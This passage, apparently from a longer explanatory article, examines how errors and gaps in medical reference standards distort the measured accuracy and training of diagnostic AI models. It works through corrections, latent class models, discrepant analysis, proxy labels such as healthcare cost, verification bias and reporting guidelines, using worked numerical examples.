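Even a moderate correlation between a new test's errors and the standard's can matter more than the standard's own errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the standard misses half of all cases but never flags a healthy person. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's apparent sensitivity equals its true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors among diseased people have a correlation of 0.4, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

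Errors correlate when two tests have trouble with the same patients. An image model and a radiologist use the same picture, so a faint lesion is hard for both. A blood test's errors depend less on how faint the lesion looks. Outcome labels therefore often come closer to conditional independence, even when they are no more accurate than an expert's verdict.

### Learning from wrong labels

A model trained on an expert's labels doesn't have to inherit all the expert's mistakes. If the expert's errors depend only on whether the patient is ill, and not on anything else in the image, then in the running example:

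P(expert says yes | image) = 0.05 + 0.75 × P(disease | image)

With enough data and flexibility, a model trained on the expert's labels learns to output the left-hand side. It gives a probability of 80% to an image that certainly shows the disease and 5% to one that certainly does not. These probabilities are wrong, but they rank patients in the right order. If every image shows with certainty whether the disease is present, a cut-off of 50% classifies every patient correctly, and the model is better than the expert it learned from because the expert's random errors have averaged out.

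Mistakes that follow a pattern in the image don't average out. If the expert misses every faint lesion, faint lesions are always labeled "healthy" in the training data, and the ideal predictor learns to call them healthy. When the expert's verdict depends entirely on the image, the ideal predictor becomes the copy in the table. The copy scores higher than the model that averaged out random slips when both are tested against new labels from the same expert, although the copy is less accurate about the actual disease.

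### Correcting for known error rates

When researchers know the standard's error rates, they can reverse the formulas. The simplest case is prevalence, for which Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the necessary adjustment. With the expert's error rates, it is:

π = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.75

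If the expert flags 12.5% of patients, the estimated prevalence is 10%. Under conditional independence, a similar calculation recovers the model's sensitivity:

sₘ = [P(both flag) − (1 − cₑ)·P(model flags)] / [P(expert flags) − (1 − cₑ)]

For the perfect model this gives (0.16 − 0.01) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 100%, the correct value. The result depends strongly on the expert's assumed specificity. If researchers assume 97% instead of 95%, the perfect model's corrected sensitivity falls to 91%.

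Correlated errors do more harm. If a model is exactly as accurate as the expert and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the correction gives the model a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 97%, which makes it look better than the expert. For the copy, the correction gives a sensitivity of 127%, which is impossible, so readers can tell that an assumption is wrong. The wrong assumption is harder to notice in the first case because 89% is believable.

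In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found seven correction methods of this kind. One gives upper and lower bounds on a test's accuracy instead of a single figure, which seems more honest when the error rates are uncertain.

The same algebra works on training labels. If a model predicts the expert's verdict, developers can subtract 0.05 from its predicted probability and divide by 0.75 to get the probability of disease. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't recover faint lesions that the expert always misses.

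### Panels and composite standards

Researchers often replace the single expert with several. A majority vote of three experts, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 99% if their errors are independent. A perfect model scored against this panel appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If all three experts miss the same 40 patients and wrongly flag the same 40 others, the panel is no better than one of them.

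Adding a more senior expert doesn't remove the problem. In their review of methods for misclassified data, Walter and Irwig warn against the temptation to assume that a senior clinician is always right, because this assumption biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

Panels can also bias a comparison between a model and the experts. When a member of a three-person panel is scored against the panel's majority, that member's vote helps decide the answer. If errors are independent, the member's apparent sensitivity is 85%, while an equally accurate model outside the panel gets 78%. A fair comparison scores each expert against a panel of other people. The FDA also recommends creating the standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects specimens. A panel that has seen the model's answers may adopt some of the model's errors.

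A panel helps training most when there are few labels. With many examples, the model averages out random labeling errors anyway, and a panel doesn't remove the errors its members share. Using a panel helps a test set more, because averaging during training doesn't correct the labels used for scoring.

A composite standard combines different tests by a fixed rule. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a set of reporting recommendations from January 2026, gives the example of pneumococcal pneumonia, for which researchers often combine culture methods such as blood and sputum cultures. The rule greatly affects the standard's accuracy. Two independent tests, each with the expert's accuracy, have a combined sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90% if one positive result is enough. If both must be positive, the sensitivity is 64% and the specificity is nearly 100%.

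Combining tests doesn't always improve the standard. In the typhoid example, the researchers added a second test that flagged many healthy people. Measured against the composite, the new test's sensitivity appeared to be 53%, when it was really 80%. When the new test's errors were strongly correlated with the second test's, at 0.7, its apparent sensitivity rose to 75%, but only because one bias was cancelling another.

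Training labels from composites that include a laboratory test have the same strengths and weaknesses as other outcome labels. A model can learn from them to detect signs that image readers overlook, but training on them also rewards shortcuts.

### Discrepant analysis

In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, researchers run a third test, the resolver, only on cases where the model and the expert disagree. They correct the original standard wherever it differs from the resolver's result. This avoids rechecking every case, which seems wasteful when the model and the expert mostly agree.

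In an FDA example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. A new test and a fallible standard are both positive for 40 people and both negative for 171. They disagree on the other nine, and the new test matches a true reference standard on eight of these.

| Basis for judging the new test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible standard | 40 of 44 (91%) | 171 of 176 (97%) |
| After discrepant analysis | 45 of 46 (98%) | 174 of 174 (100%) |
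| True condition | 44 of 51 (86%) | 168 of 169 (99%) |

The revision brought the specificity slightly closer to the truth but moved the sensitivity further away, from 5 percentage points too high to 12. The tests agreed on 211 people but were wrong about seven of them, missing six cases and flagging one healthy person. Nobody rechecked these 211 people, so the seven errors stayed in the table as correct answers. The revision can only turn disagreements into agreements, and the FDA notes that even resolving them by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement.

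Developers run the same risk when they clean a dataset by reviewing only the labels that differ from a model's output. The review can remove real mistakes, which helps training, but it misses every mistake that the model shares with the label. If the developers clean their test set this way, the model's score cannot fall.

The resolver's results are still useful if researchers leave the original table unchanged. Cases where both tests are right or both are wrong do not affect the difference between their error counts. In the nine cases where the tests disagreed, the new test was right eight times and wrong once, so it made seven fewer errors than the old standard. The totals cannot be worked out from these nine cases alone. The new test actually made 8 errors and the old standard 15, but the rechecked results would be the same if the totals were 1 and 8.

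This works only if the resolver is a proper reference standard. Another fallible test may make some of the same errors as one of the two methods being compared, and the FDA says that such a resolver provides little or no usable information about the new test.

### Two tests in two populations

Latent class models estimate the unknown true state together with every test's accuracy. If the two tests are an expert and an AI model at one hospital, there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The results fall into four cells (both positive, both negative and two kinds of disagreement). The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers, or degrees of freedom.

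Hui and Walter showed that a second population can supply the missing degrees of freedom. It adds three degrees of freedom and, if each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, only one unknown, the second prevalence. There are then six degrees of freedom for six unknowns. In general, R tests in S populations give (2ᴿ − 1)S degrees of freedom for 2R + S unknowns, so three tests are also enough in a single population, with seven degrees of freedom for seven unknowns.

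The method can be pictured by plotting each hospital as a point with three coordinates: the share of patients flagged by the expert, the share flagged by the model and the share flagged by both. Every hospital has a mix of diseased and healthy patients, so its point lies on the straight line between an imaginary hospital where every patient is diseased and one where none is. Two real hospitals determine the line. At the two imaginary hospitals, conditional independence makes the share flagged by both equal to the product of the other two shares. In general, only two points on the line meet this condition, and their coordinates give the sensitivities and false positive rates of the expert and the model.

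Swapping the "ill" and "healthy" points gives an equally good fit, but each test's sensitivity becomes its former false positive rate. Researchers rule out this solution by assuming that at least one test is better than chance. The prevalences at the two hospitals must also differ, since otherwise the hospitals give only one point, which doesn't determine a line.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux and the newer Tine. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern US and 1,322 in a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

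This agreement is encouraging, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and their results can't be used to check specificity. The tests are also an awkward choice because both rely on a skin reaction, while Hui and Walter suggest that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, "e.g. X-ray versus blood test".

### When the assumptions fail

The six unknowns use all six degrees of freedom, leaving none to test the assumptions. Suppose the expert and the model each have a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95%. If their errors are correlated at 0.2, the method estimates 84% sensitivity and 96% specificity for both. At 0.5, it estimates 90% and 98%. If the model copies the expert, it estimates 100% on both measures for each of them.

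Adding hospitals does not expose this error if the correlation is the same everywhere, because each new hospital's point falls on the same line and the wrong solution still fits exactly.

Differences in accuracy between populations cause another kind of error. Suppose the disease is more advanced at hospital A, so the expert and the model each detect 90% of cases there but only 60% at hospital B. Suppose also that the prevalence is 50% at A and 10% at B, the specificity is 95% everywhere, and the errors are independent. The method then estimates a sensitivity of 92% for both tests, which is higher than at either hospital, and a prevalence of 4% at B instead of 10%. Data from more hospitals can reveal this error, because their points need not fall on one line. A model that relies on a shortcut is especially likely to break the assumption of equal accuracy, since a shortcut by definition works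 better in some places than in others.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the method to two classifiers of breast tumours, without using the true diagnoses. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about three percentage points of the actual rates, but the fourth estimate was 31% when the actual rate was 21%. A statistical model had formed the two "populations" by grouping the tumours according to their features. Such groups may differ in how hard the tumours are to classify as well as in how many are malignant.

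### More tests and dependent errors

With more tests, researchers can relax the independence assumption for particular pairs. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluates four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Its analysis allows for dependence between two versions of the ELISA, a laboratory test, because both measure the same biological process. By the same reasoning, an analysis needs to allow for dependence between two radiologists reading the same X-ray, or between a radiologist and an image model.

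*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* applies the approach to tests for campylobacter, a gut infection. Bacterial culture, the traditional test, rarely gives a false positive but misses a fair number of cases. All the newer tests looked worse when culture was treated as correct than they did in the latent class estimates. In the preferred model, fitted to 623 samples, two of the newer tests had sensitivities above 97% and specificities of about 98% and 99%. This is evidence that the newer tests are better than culture, but it depends on the model having the right dependence structure.

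Data often cannot confirm that structure. According to a summary by NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) found that the estimates are sensitive to the assumed dependence between tests, yet competing models are generally nearly impossible to tell apart. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for the estimates from three tests and concludes that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

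Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, used 504,000 simulated datasets to measure the bias from wrongly assuming that tests err independently. Each dataset had four tests, with errors correlated only between tests 1 and 2 and only among diseased people. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in some datasets. It also tended to underestimate the specificity of tests 3 and 4. Larger samples made the results more misleading. With 5,000 people, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 5% of the time.

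The standard checks for dependence usually pointed to the wrong tests. A common plot of unexplained correlations flagged the correlated pair in 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the other pair, tests 3 and 4, in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to fit whichever two tests agree most, usually the correlated pair, so the misfit appears elsewhere. The plot worked as intended in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two.

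Mistakes in the reference standard make it hard to discover that a model outperforms radiologists. If several radiologists miss the same sign, their agreement looks like accuracy, and a model that detects the sign seems unreliable.

### Several annotators

Developers who pay several people to label each example face the same estimation problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addressed it for patient records, where observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Its method estimates each observer's error rates and can handle questions with more than two possible answers.

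The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between estimating annotators' error rates and estimating the true labels. It can start from the majority label for each example and use these labels to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. It uses the new probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

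The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose one annotator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while two others each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%. If the first says "disease" and the others say "healthy", the majority vote is "healthy", but at a prevalence of 20% the probability of disease is about 60%. Developers can train on that probability instead of converting it to a yes or no.

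The usual version of the method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose two radiologists, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, always give the same answer, and the third annotator is a perfect model. In the best fit, the radiologists are infallible and the perfect model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the same figures as at the start of the worked example, where one expert's answers counted as the truth.

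### Evidence that a model beats its experts

Using a panel of experts as the reference standard can show that a model beats an individual expert if the individual's errors are mostly random slips that colleagues would catch. But if the model detects something the whole profession overlooks, each such detection counts as a false alarm, so the comparison can't reveal the advantage. Corrections for errors in the reference standard and latent class models can reveal it, but only if their assumptions about errors hold. Those assumptions are hardest to defend when the model learned from the experts' labels or uses the same images as the experts.

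The most direct evidence comes from rechecking the disagreements against a better reference standard. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of nine. If the two tests were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so nine rechecked cases gave reasonable evidence about which test was better.

Estimating how accurate the better test is takes more work. The FDA suggests applying the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weighting the results to avoid verification bias. The sample may have to be large. In the example, only seven of the 211 agreements were wrong, so a sample of 30 would contain about one error on average. But according to NIH, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having a true reference standard for even a small percentage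 of cases makes latent class estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests.

Among the 1,000 patients in the worked example, the perfect model disagrees with the expert on 80, and biopsies would show that the model was right about all of them. The copy makes the same 80 mistakes as the expert, so there are no disagreements to show which patients to recheck. Biopsies of 100 patients chosen at random would find about eight of its errors.

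## When the reference standard measures something else or is missing for some cases

Even an error-free reference standard can mislead if it measures something other than the condition that matters for treatment, or if doctors used it only on people they already suspected of being ill.

Suppose researchers want to know how well a scan finds bowel polyps that need further investigation. Their reference standard is colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. If the doctor overlooks a large polyp, the colonoscopy result is wrong. A different problem arises if the doctor correctly records a polyp 3 millimetres wide and the researchers therefore count the patient as diseased. The result is accurate, but polyps that small carry little risk, so they are not the condition the researchers want the scan to find.

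A second colonoscopy might reveal the overlooked polyp, but it would only confirm that the tiny one is there. Latent class models don't help with the tiny one either, because they estimate how well the tests detect whatever condition the results have in common, which could be "any polyp".

### Choosing a target condition by its consequences

A test can appear much more or less accurate depending on how the disease is defined. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for a CT scan of the bowel and an ultrasound scan of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain.

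| Test | Definition of disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CT of the bowel | Polyp of at least 10 mm | 93% |
| CT of the bowel | Polyp of at least 6 mm | 86% |
| CT of the bowel | Polyp of any size | As low as 45% |
| Carotid ultrasound | Artery narrowed by 70–99% | 89% |
| Carotid ultrasound | Artery narrowed by 50–69% | 36% |

Lord and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the target condition based on the decision the test will guide. If doctors use the test to decide who needs further investigation, the threshold should come from studies of what happens to patients with milder and more severe disease. Because of such studies, doctors commonly regard a carotid artery narrowed by at least half as clinically important. If doctors use the test to decide who has surgery, the threshold should come from treatment trials, which show that surgery's benefits clearly exceed its harms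 only when the artery is narrowed by 70–99%. The relevant sensitivity for choosing surgical patients is therefore 89%.

The target condition can be a need for treatment rather than a disease. Lord and colleagues describe a study of scans for acute abdominal pain that used "needs treatment within 24 hours" rather than a diagnosis such as appendicitis. But many researchers don't report the figures needed for a decision. Of 41 studies of carotid imaging in one review, 30 gave no data for the standard category of 50–99% narrowing, and 12 gave none for 70–99%.

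Developers make the same choice when they label training data. If they label every polyp "diseased" and most polyps are tiny, training mainly rewards the model for finding tiny polyps. A model trained on the 10 mm threshold may look worse at finding polyps overall but be more useful for deciding who needs a colonoscopy.

### When a new test should replace the old standard

Consequences can also help when a new test seems better than the reference standard and nothing more accurate exists to compare them with. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) propose using a "fair umpire" to examine the cases where the two disagree. This may be another test, the patient's exposure to a known cause, the response to treatment or the later course of the illness. It can be imperfect, but it must be able to distinguish disease from its absence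 and must not be biased towards either test.

Suppose a model is right in 80% of its disagreements with radiologists, and the reference standard is right 70% of the time, whether the model or the radiologist is correct. The reference standard will match the model in 62% of the disagreements (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Its errors make the model's lead look smaller, but they can't reverse it as long as the reference standard is right more than half the time.

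An unfair umpire can reverse the result. If the model is right in 80% of its disagreements with the radiologists, but the umpire is right 90% of the time when the radiologists are right and only 30% of the time when the model is, the umpire will agree with the model in just 26% of the disagreements. This is why the FDA puts little trust in fallible umpires, and why fairness is the part of the proposal that researchers most need to defend. A patient's later illness is a plausible umpire between two readings of an image, but only if the readings did not lead to different treatment, which can affect whether the patient becomes ill.

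There are still no formal rules for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026), screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that were relevant. Six of these had established a standard for a particular condition, and five of the six used a composite. White and colleagues propose a workflow whose last step is to assess whether adopting the new test would improve patients' care.

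### Disease that no treatment trial has defined

Treatment trials enrol patients identified by existing tests, so a model that finds cases those tests miss is finding patients unlike those in the trials. Lord and colleagues cite CT angiography, which detects more blood clots in the lungs than an older type of scan. Some of the extra clots may be small and of uncertain importance, so patients may benefit less from the higher sensitivity than expected.

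*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) sets out two assumptions that doctors need before they apply existing trial evidence to the extra cases. The patients' risk without treatment must be high enough to justify treating them, and the treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as it did in the trials.

Suppose a treatment halves the risk of a stroke but seriously harms 3 in every 100 patients. Among patients with a 20% risk of stroke, treating 100 people prevents 10 strokes. If the extra cases have a 4% risk, treating 100 of them prevents 2 strokes and still harms 3 people. Treatment could therefore leave these patients worse off overall, even if the model is right about the disease in all of them.

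Staub and colleagues apply the argument to MRI for breast cancer. MRI finds areas of cancer that conventional imaging misses, and women with these findings often have more extensive surgery. It also gives false positives, which lead to extra biopsies and sometimes to unnecessary mastectomies. Even for true positives, nobody had established that the more extensive surgery improved women's health. Where such doubts remain, Staub and colleagues recommend randomised trials of treatment in the newly identified patients.

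A later event is a better label than a biopsy in one respect, because a model that accurately predicts strokes provides evidence for the first of the two assumptions, that the flagged patients are at high risk. Whether treatment would lower that risk is still unknown. When a model reports "disease" in an image that looks clear to a radiologist, a biopsy can confirm the abnormal cells, but someone still has to find out whether patients with such images benefit from treatment.

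### Proxy labels

Records often contain no measurement of the target condition, so developers train on something related to it, called a proxy. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for analysing proxies used to support human decisions. In this framework, Y\* is the target people care about, such as medical need, and Y is the recorded label, such as the cost of care. X is the information available to the model, Z is information only the human decision-maker has, and D is the decision.

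In their causal diagram, an arrow from Y\* to Y means that the proxy depends on the target, and an arrow from D to Y means that the decision affects the recorded outcome. They use the diagram to identify five sources of what they call target variable bias.

| Source of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error: Y differs systematically from Y\* | Re-arrest stands in for reoffending, but police do not catch everyone equally often |
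| Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome | A pupil who would have failed passes after tutoring |
| Selective labels: the outcome is visible only after some decisions | Nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done on bail |
| Selection bias: information behind past decisions shaped who is in the data | Courts seldom released members of one group, so the data contain few of their outcomes |
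| Confounding: unrecorded information affected both decision and outcome | A doctor acted on a test result that the model's data lack |

Measurement error can affect any proxy. The other four arise only when the decision influences the outcome. For example, a patient's recovery usually depends on what someone decides, but whether a photograph contains a forest does not.

Guerdan and colleagues then separate two models that developers tend to merge. A measurement model estimates Y\* from the records, and a prediction model learns to predict that estimate from X. Using the recorded label unchanged is also a measurement model that assumes Y = Y\*. Held-out test data can check only the prediction model, because nobody has recorded Y\* for the test cases either. A high test score therefore shows that the model predicts the label, but not whether the label is a good measure of the target.

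Checking the measurement model requires other kinds of evidence. Developers can test whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts other plausible proxies, or calculate how large the measurement error would have to be to overturn their conclusions. They can also use the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which they imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what concerns would remain.

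Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people work with models. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the proxy was the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of the 72 experiments varied the effect of decisions on outcomes.

### Healthcare cost as a measure of need

One well-documented proxy failure involves an algorithm that helped US health systems decide which patients should receive extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year, and hospitals treated predicted cost as a measure of need. The algorithm did not use race as an input. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large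 academic hospital.

The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The score understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill near the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

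The two results are consistent because Black patients received less care for the same illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare and mistrust of the health system. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

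The Oracle Test would have exposed the problem, because even a perfect prediction of cost would give a low score to a very ill patient who receives little care. A more accurate model or a larger dataset would only reproduce the gap between cost and need more closely. The fault differs from a shortcut because the algorithm used cues that really predicted its label.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those at or above the 97th percentile when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was only modestly worse at predicting costs. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

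Doctors who saw the scores made the final decision about many patients, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases, so the count could understate need in the same group that cost does. The main finding is more convincing because laboratory results and blood pressure readings also indicated more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure in Black patients at the same score. According to Chicago Booth, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked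 with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health. The new label reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

### Partial verification

The cost algorithm had a label for every patient, but when the reference standard is invasive or expensive, many patients have none. In a BMJ blog post, O'Sullivan gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer whose investigators offer colonoscopy only to people who test positive. If the investigators count everyone else as healthy, they record no missed cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 100%, however many cancers the test misses.

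Researchers call this partial verification. It causes verification bias whenever a person's chance of receiving the reference standard depends on the result of the test under study. The bias can be large even when doctors also biopsy some people with negative results. For example, suppose a model examines 1,000 people and flags 200.

| | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
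|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 76 | 720 | 800 |

The naive calculation uses only the 240 people who had a biopsy. Among them, the model flagged 80 of the 84 with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and cleared 76 of the 156 without it, a specificity of 49%. Both figures are misleading because doctors biopsied 80% of the people the model flagged but only 10% of those it cleared. The calculation therefore underrepresents people the model cleared, both correctly and incorrectly.

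The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, works from the results within each row. Half of the flagged people who had a biopsy had cancer, so the correction assumes that half of all 200 did, which gives 100 cases. Of the unflagged people who had a biopsy, 5% had cancer, so it assumes 40 cases among all 800. Then:

corrected sensitivity = 100 / (100 + 40) = 71%

corrected specificity = 760 / (760 + 100) = 88%

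The same calculation puts the prevalence at 14%, although 35% of the biopsies found cancer.

The corrected sensitivity is much less precise than one might expect from 1,000 patients. Each unflagged person who had a biopsy represents ten people, so the four cancers found in that group count as 40. Four cases in 80 are compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 12.3%, which would put the sensitivity between about 90% and 50%. More biopsies among the unflagged would narrow this range far more than more biopsies among the flagged.

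### When doctors choose biopsies on unrecorded grounds

The correction assumes that, among people with the same model result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. Statisticians call results "missing at random" when, as Castro and colleagues put it, missingness depends on observed variables. The assumption would hold if the researchers had chosen the 80 unflagged people at random, but doctors normally choose whom to biopsy for a reason.

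Suppose 100 of the 800 unflagged people have a lump that a doctor can feel. Doctors biopsy 40 of these 100 and find three cancers, and they biopsy 40 of the other 700 and find one. The totals are the same as before, with four cancers in 80 biopsies. But the estimate is now 7.5 cancers among people with a lump and 17.5 among the rest, or 25 in all. The model's estimated sensitivity is therefore 100 / 125 = 80%.

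Researchers can make this calculation only if someone recorded the lumps. If nobody did, they will report 71%, and they won't be able to detect the mistake from the data. The error can also go in the opposite direction. If doctors avoid biopsies in frail patients, and frail patients have more cancer, the correction will undercount the cancers the model missed and overstate its sensitivity.

Without any assumption about the people who had no biopsy, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. It would be 97% if all 40 flagged people in this group had cancer and none of the 720 unflagged people did, and 10% if the reverse were true. Researchers can report how the estimate changes under less extreme assumptions, but only biopsies or adequate follow-up of a random sample of this group would replace the assumptions with evidence.

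### Differential verification

Biopsies are hard to justify for people who seem healthy, so researchers often use a different reference standard for them, such as a year of follow-up. This practice, called differential verification, gives everyone a label, but the labels don't all mean the same thing.

Suppose all 200 flagged people have a biopsy, which finds 100 cancers, and the researchers follow the other 800 for a year. If 40 of the 800 have cancer but only 16 fall ill within the year, the researchers will count the other 24 as healthy. They will calculate the model's sensitivity as 86% (100 of 116 cancers), when it is actually 71% (100 of 140).

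Whether this is an error depends on the target condition. If the aim is to find every cancer, follow-up missed 24 of them. If the aim is to find cancers that cause illness within a year, 16 is the right count for the unflagged group, and the biopsy count for the flagged group is probably too high. Neither definition fits both groups, so the 86% has no clear meaning.

### How missing results enter training data

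Before a model exists, doctors usually choose whom to biopsy based on their own suspicion. Developers who collect the results for training can either leave out people who had no biopsy or label them "healthy".

Labelling patients without a biopsy as healthy puts doctors' mistakes back into the data, because any cancer that the doctor did not suspect is recorded as a healthy case. Most of the negative labels are then doctors' judgments, even though the dataset appears to consist of biopsy results.

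Leaving out people who had no biopsy causes less trouble if doctors decide whom to biopsy from the image alone. Castro and colleagues point out that the relation between image and diagnosis is then the same in the selected cases as in everyone. But training still gives too much weight to suspicious-looking cases, and the model has to extrapolate to any kind of image that never leads doctors to order a biopsy.

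Doctors usually know more than the image shows. Suppose they biopsy every mole that looks irregular or that the patient says has bled. Of 200 irregular moles, 40 are cancerous. Of 800 regular-looking moles, 40 have bled, and 10 of those are cancerous. Of the other 760, 4 are cancerous.

Among all the moles, 20% of the irregular ones and fewer than 2% of the regular ones are cancerous. Among the biopsied moles, 20% of the irregular ones and 25% of the regular ones are cancerous. A model trained on photographs of the biopsied moles would learn that regular-looking moles are more dangerous, because the only regular moles in its data are those that bled. Testing it on more biopsied moles from the same clinic would make this mistake look correct.

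Weighting can undo some of this selection. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, developers could count each flagged person's biopsy result 1.25 times and each unflagged person's 10 times. This relies on the same assumption as the Begg and Greenes correction. Weighting can't help with the moles, because doctors never biopsied a regular mole that hadn't bled. The developers would need reliable diagnoses for a sample of such moles.

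Selective labels cause the same problem outside medicine. Guerdan and colleagues note that models predicting re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts have historically denied bail.

### What reporting and bias tools ask for

Two families of tools address these problems. Reporting guidelines tell authors what to disclose, and tools for assessing bias help reviewers judge the result.

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains each item in STARD 2015, the reporting guideline for accuracy studies. Authors should describe the reference standard, justify choosing it over any alternatives, explain how they handled missing results and provide a flow diagram of participants. They should also report how severe the disease was in participants who had it, which helps readers recognise a study in which many of the polyps were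 tiny.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds requirements for studies of AI systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), these cover the dataset's source, annotation and processing, the algorithm's development, and any external evaluation. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions, either of which could discourage authors from using it properly. A related guideline, TRIPOD+AI, covers clinical prediction models.

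Reviewers use QUADAS-3 to assess finished studies. According to the University of Bristol, they first define an ideal test accuracy trial for each question, then draw a flow diagram for each study and select the accuracy estimates to judge. In the worked example, an ideal trial might biopsy all 1,000 people, and the flow diagram would show that 760 were not biopsied.

*QUADAS-3* (2026) judges each estimate of accuracy, whereas the previous version judged a study as a whole. This helps when a scan finds large polyps well but small ones poorly. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) therefore calls for separate assessments when several target conditions matter to a review. It also recommends recording any changes made to QUADAS-C, an extension for comparing tests, such as a model against clinicians. QUADAS-C covers whether the tests were used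 on the same patients and whether readers of one test knew the other's results.

In 2011, Lord and colleagues complained that existing guidelines gave no advice on choosing a target condition. Reviewers now have more help, including a separate framework for judging whether a study's target condition fits the question. The University of Bristol lists this framework among its QUADAS publications.

Good reporting would be enough to fix the simplest error in the worked example, because any reader could use the numbers in the flow diagram to replace the 95% sensitivity with 71%. To get the better estimate of 80%, the reader would also need to know which patients had a lump, and a study can report that only if the doctors recorded it.

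## Medical images labelled by experts and by outcomes

The most direct way to find out how labels affect a model is to train two copies of it on the same images, changing only the labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses replacing clinicians' labels with labels from AI systems, lists what such a comparison should hold constant: the base model, cases, number of labels, training methods, computing power and evaluation conditions.

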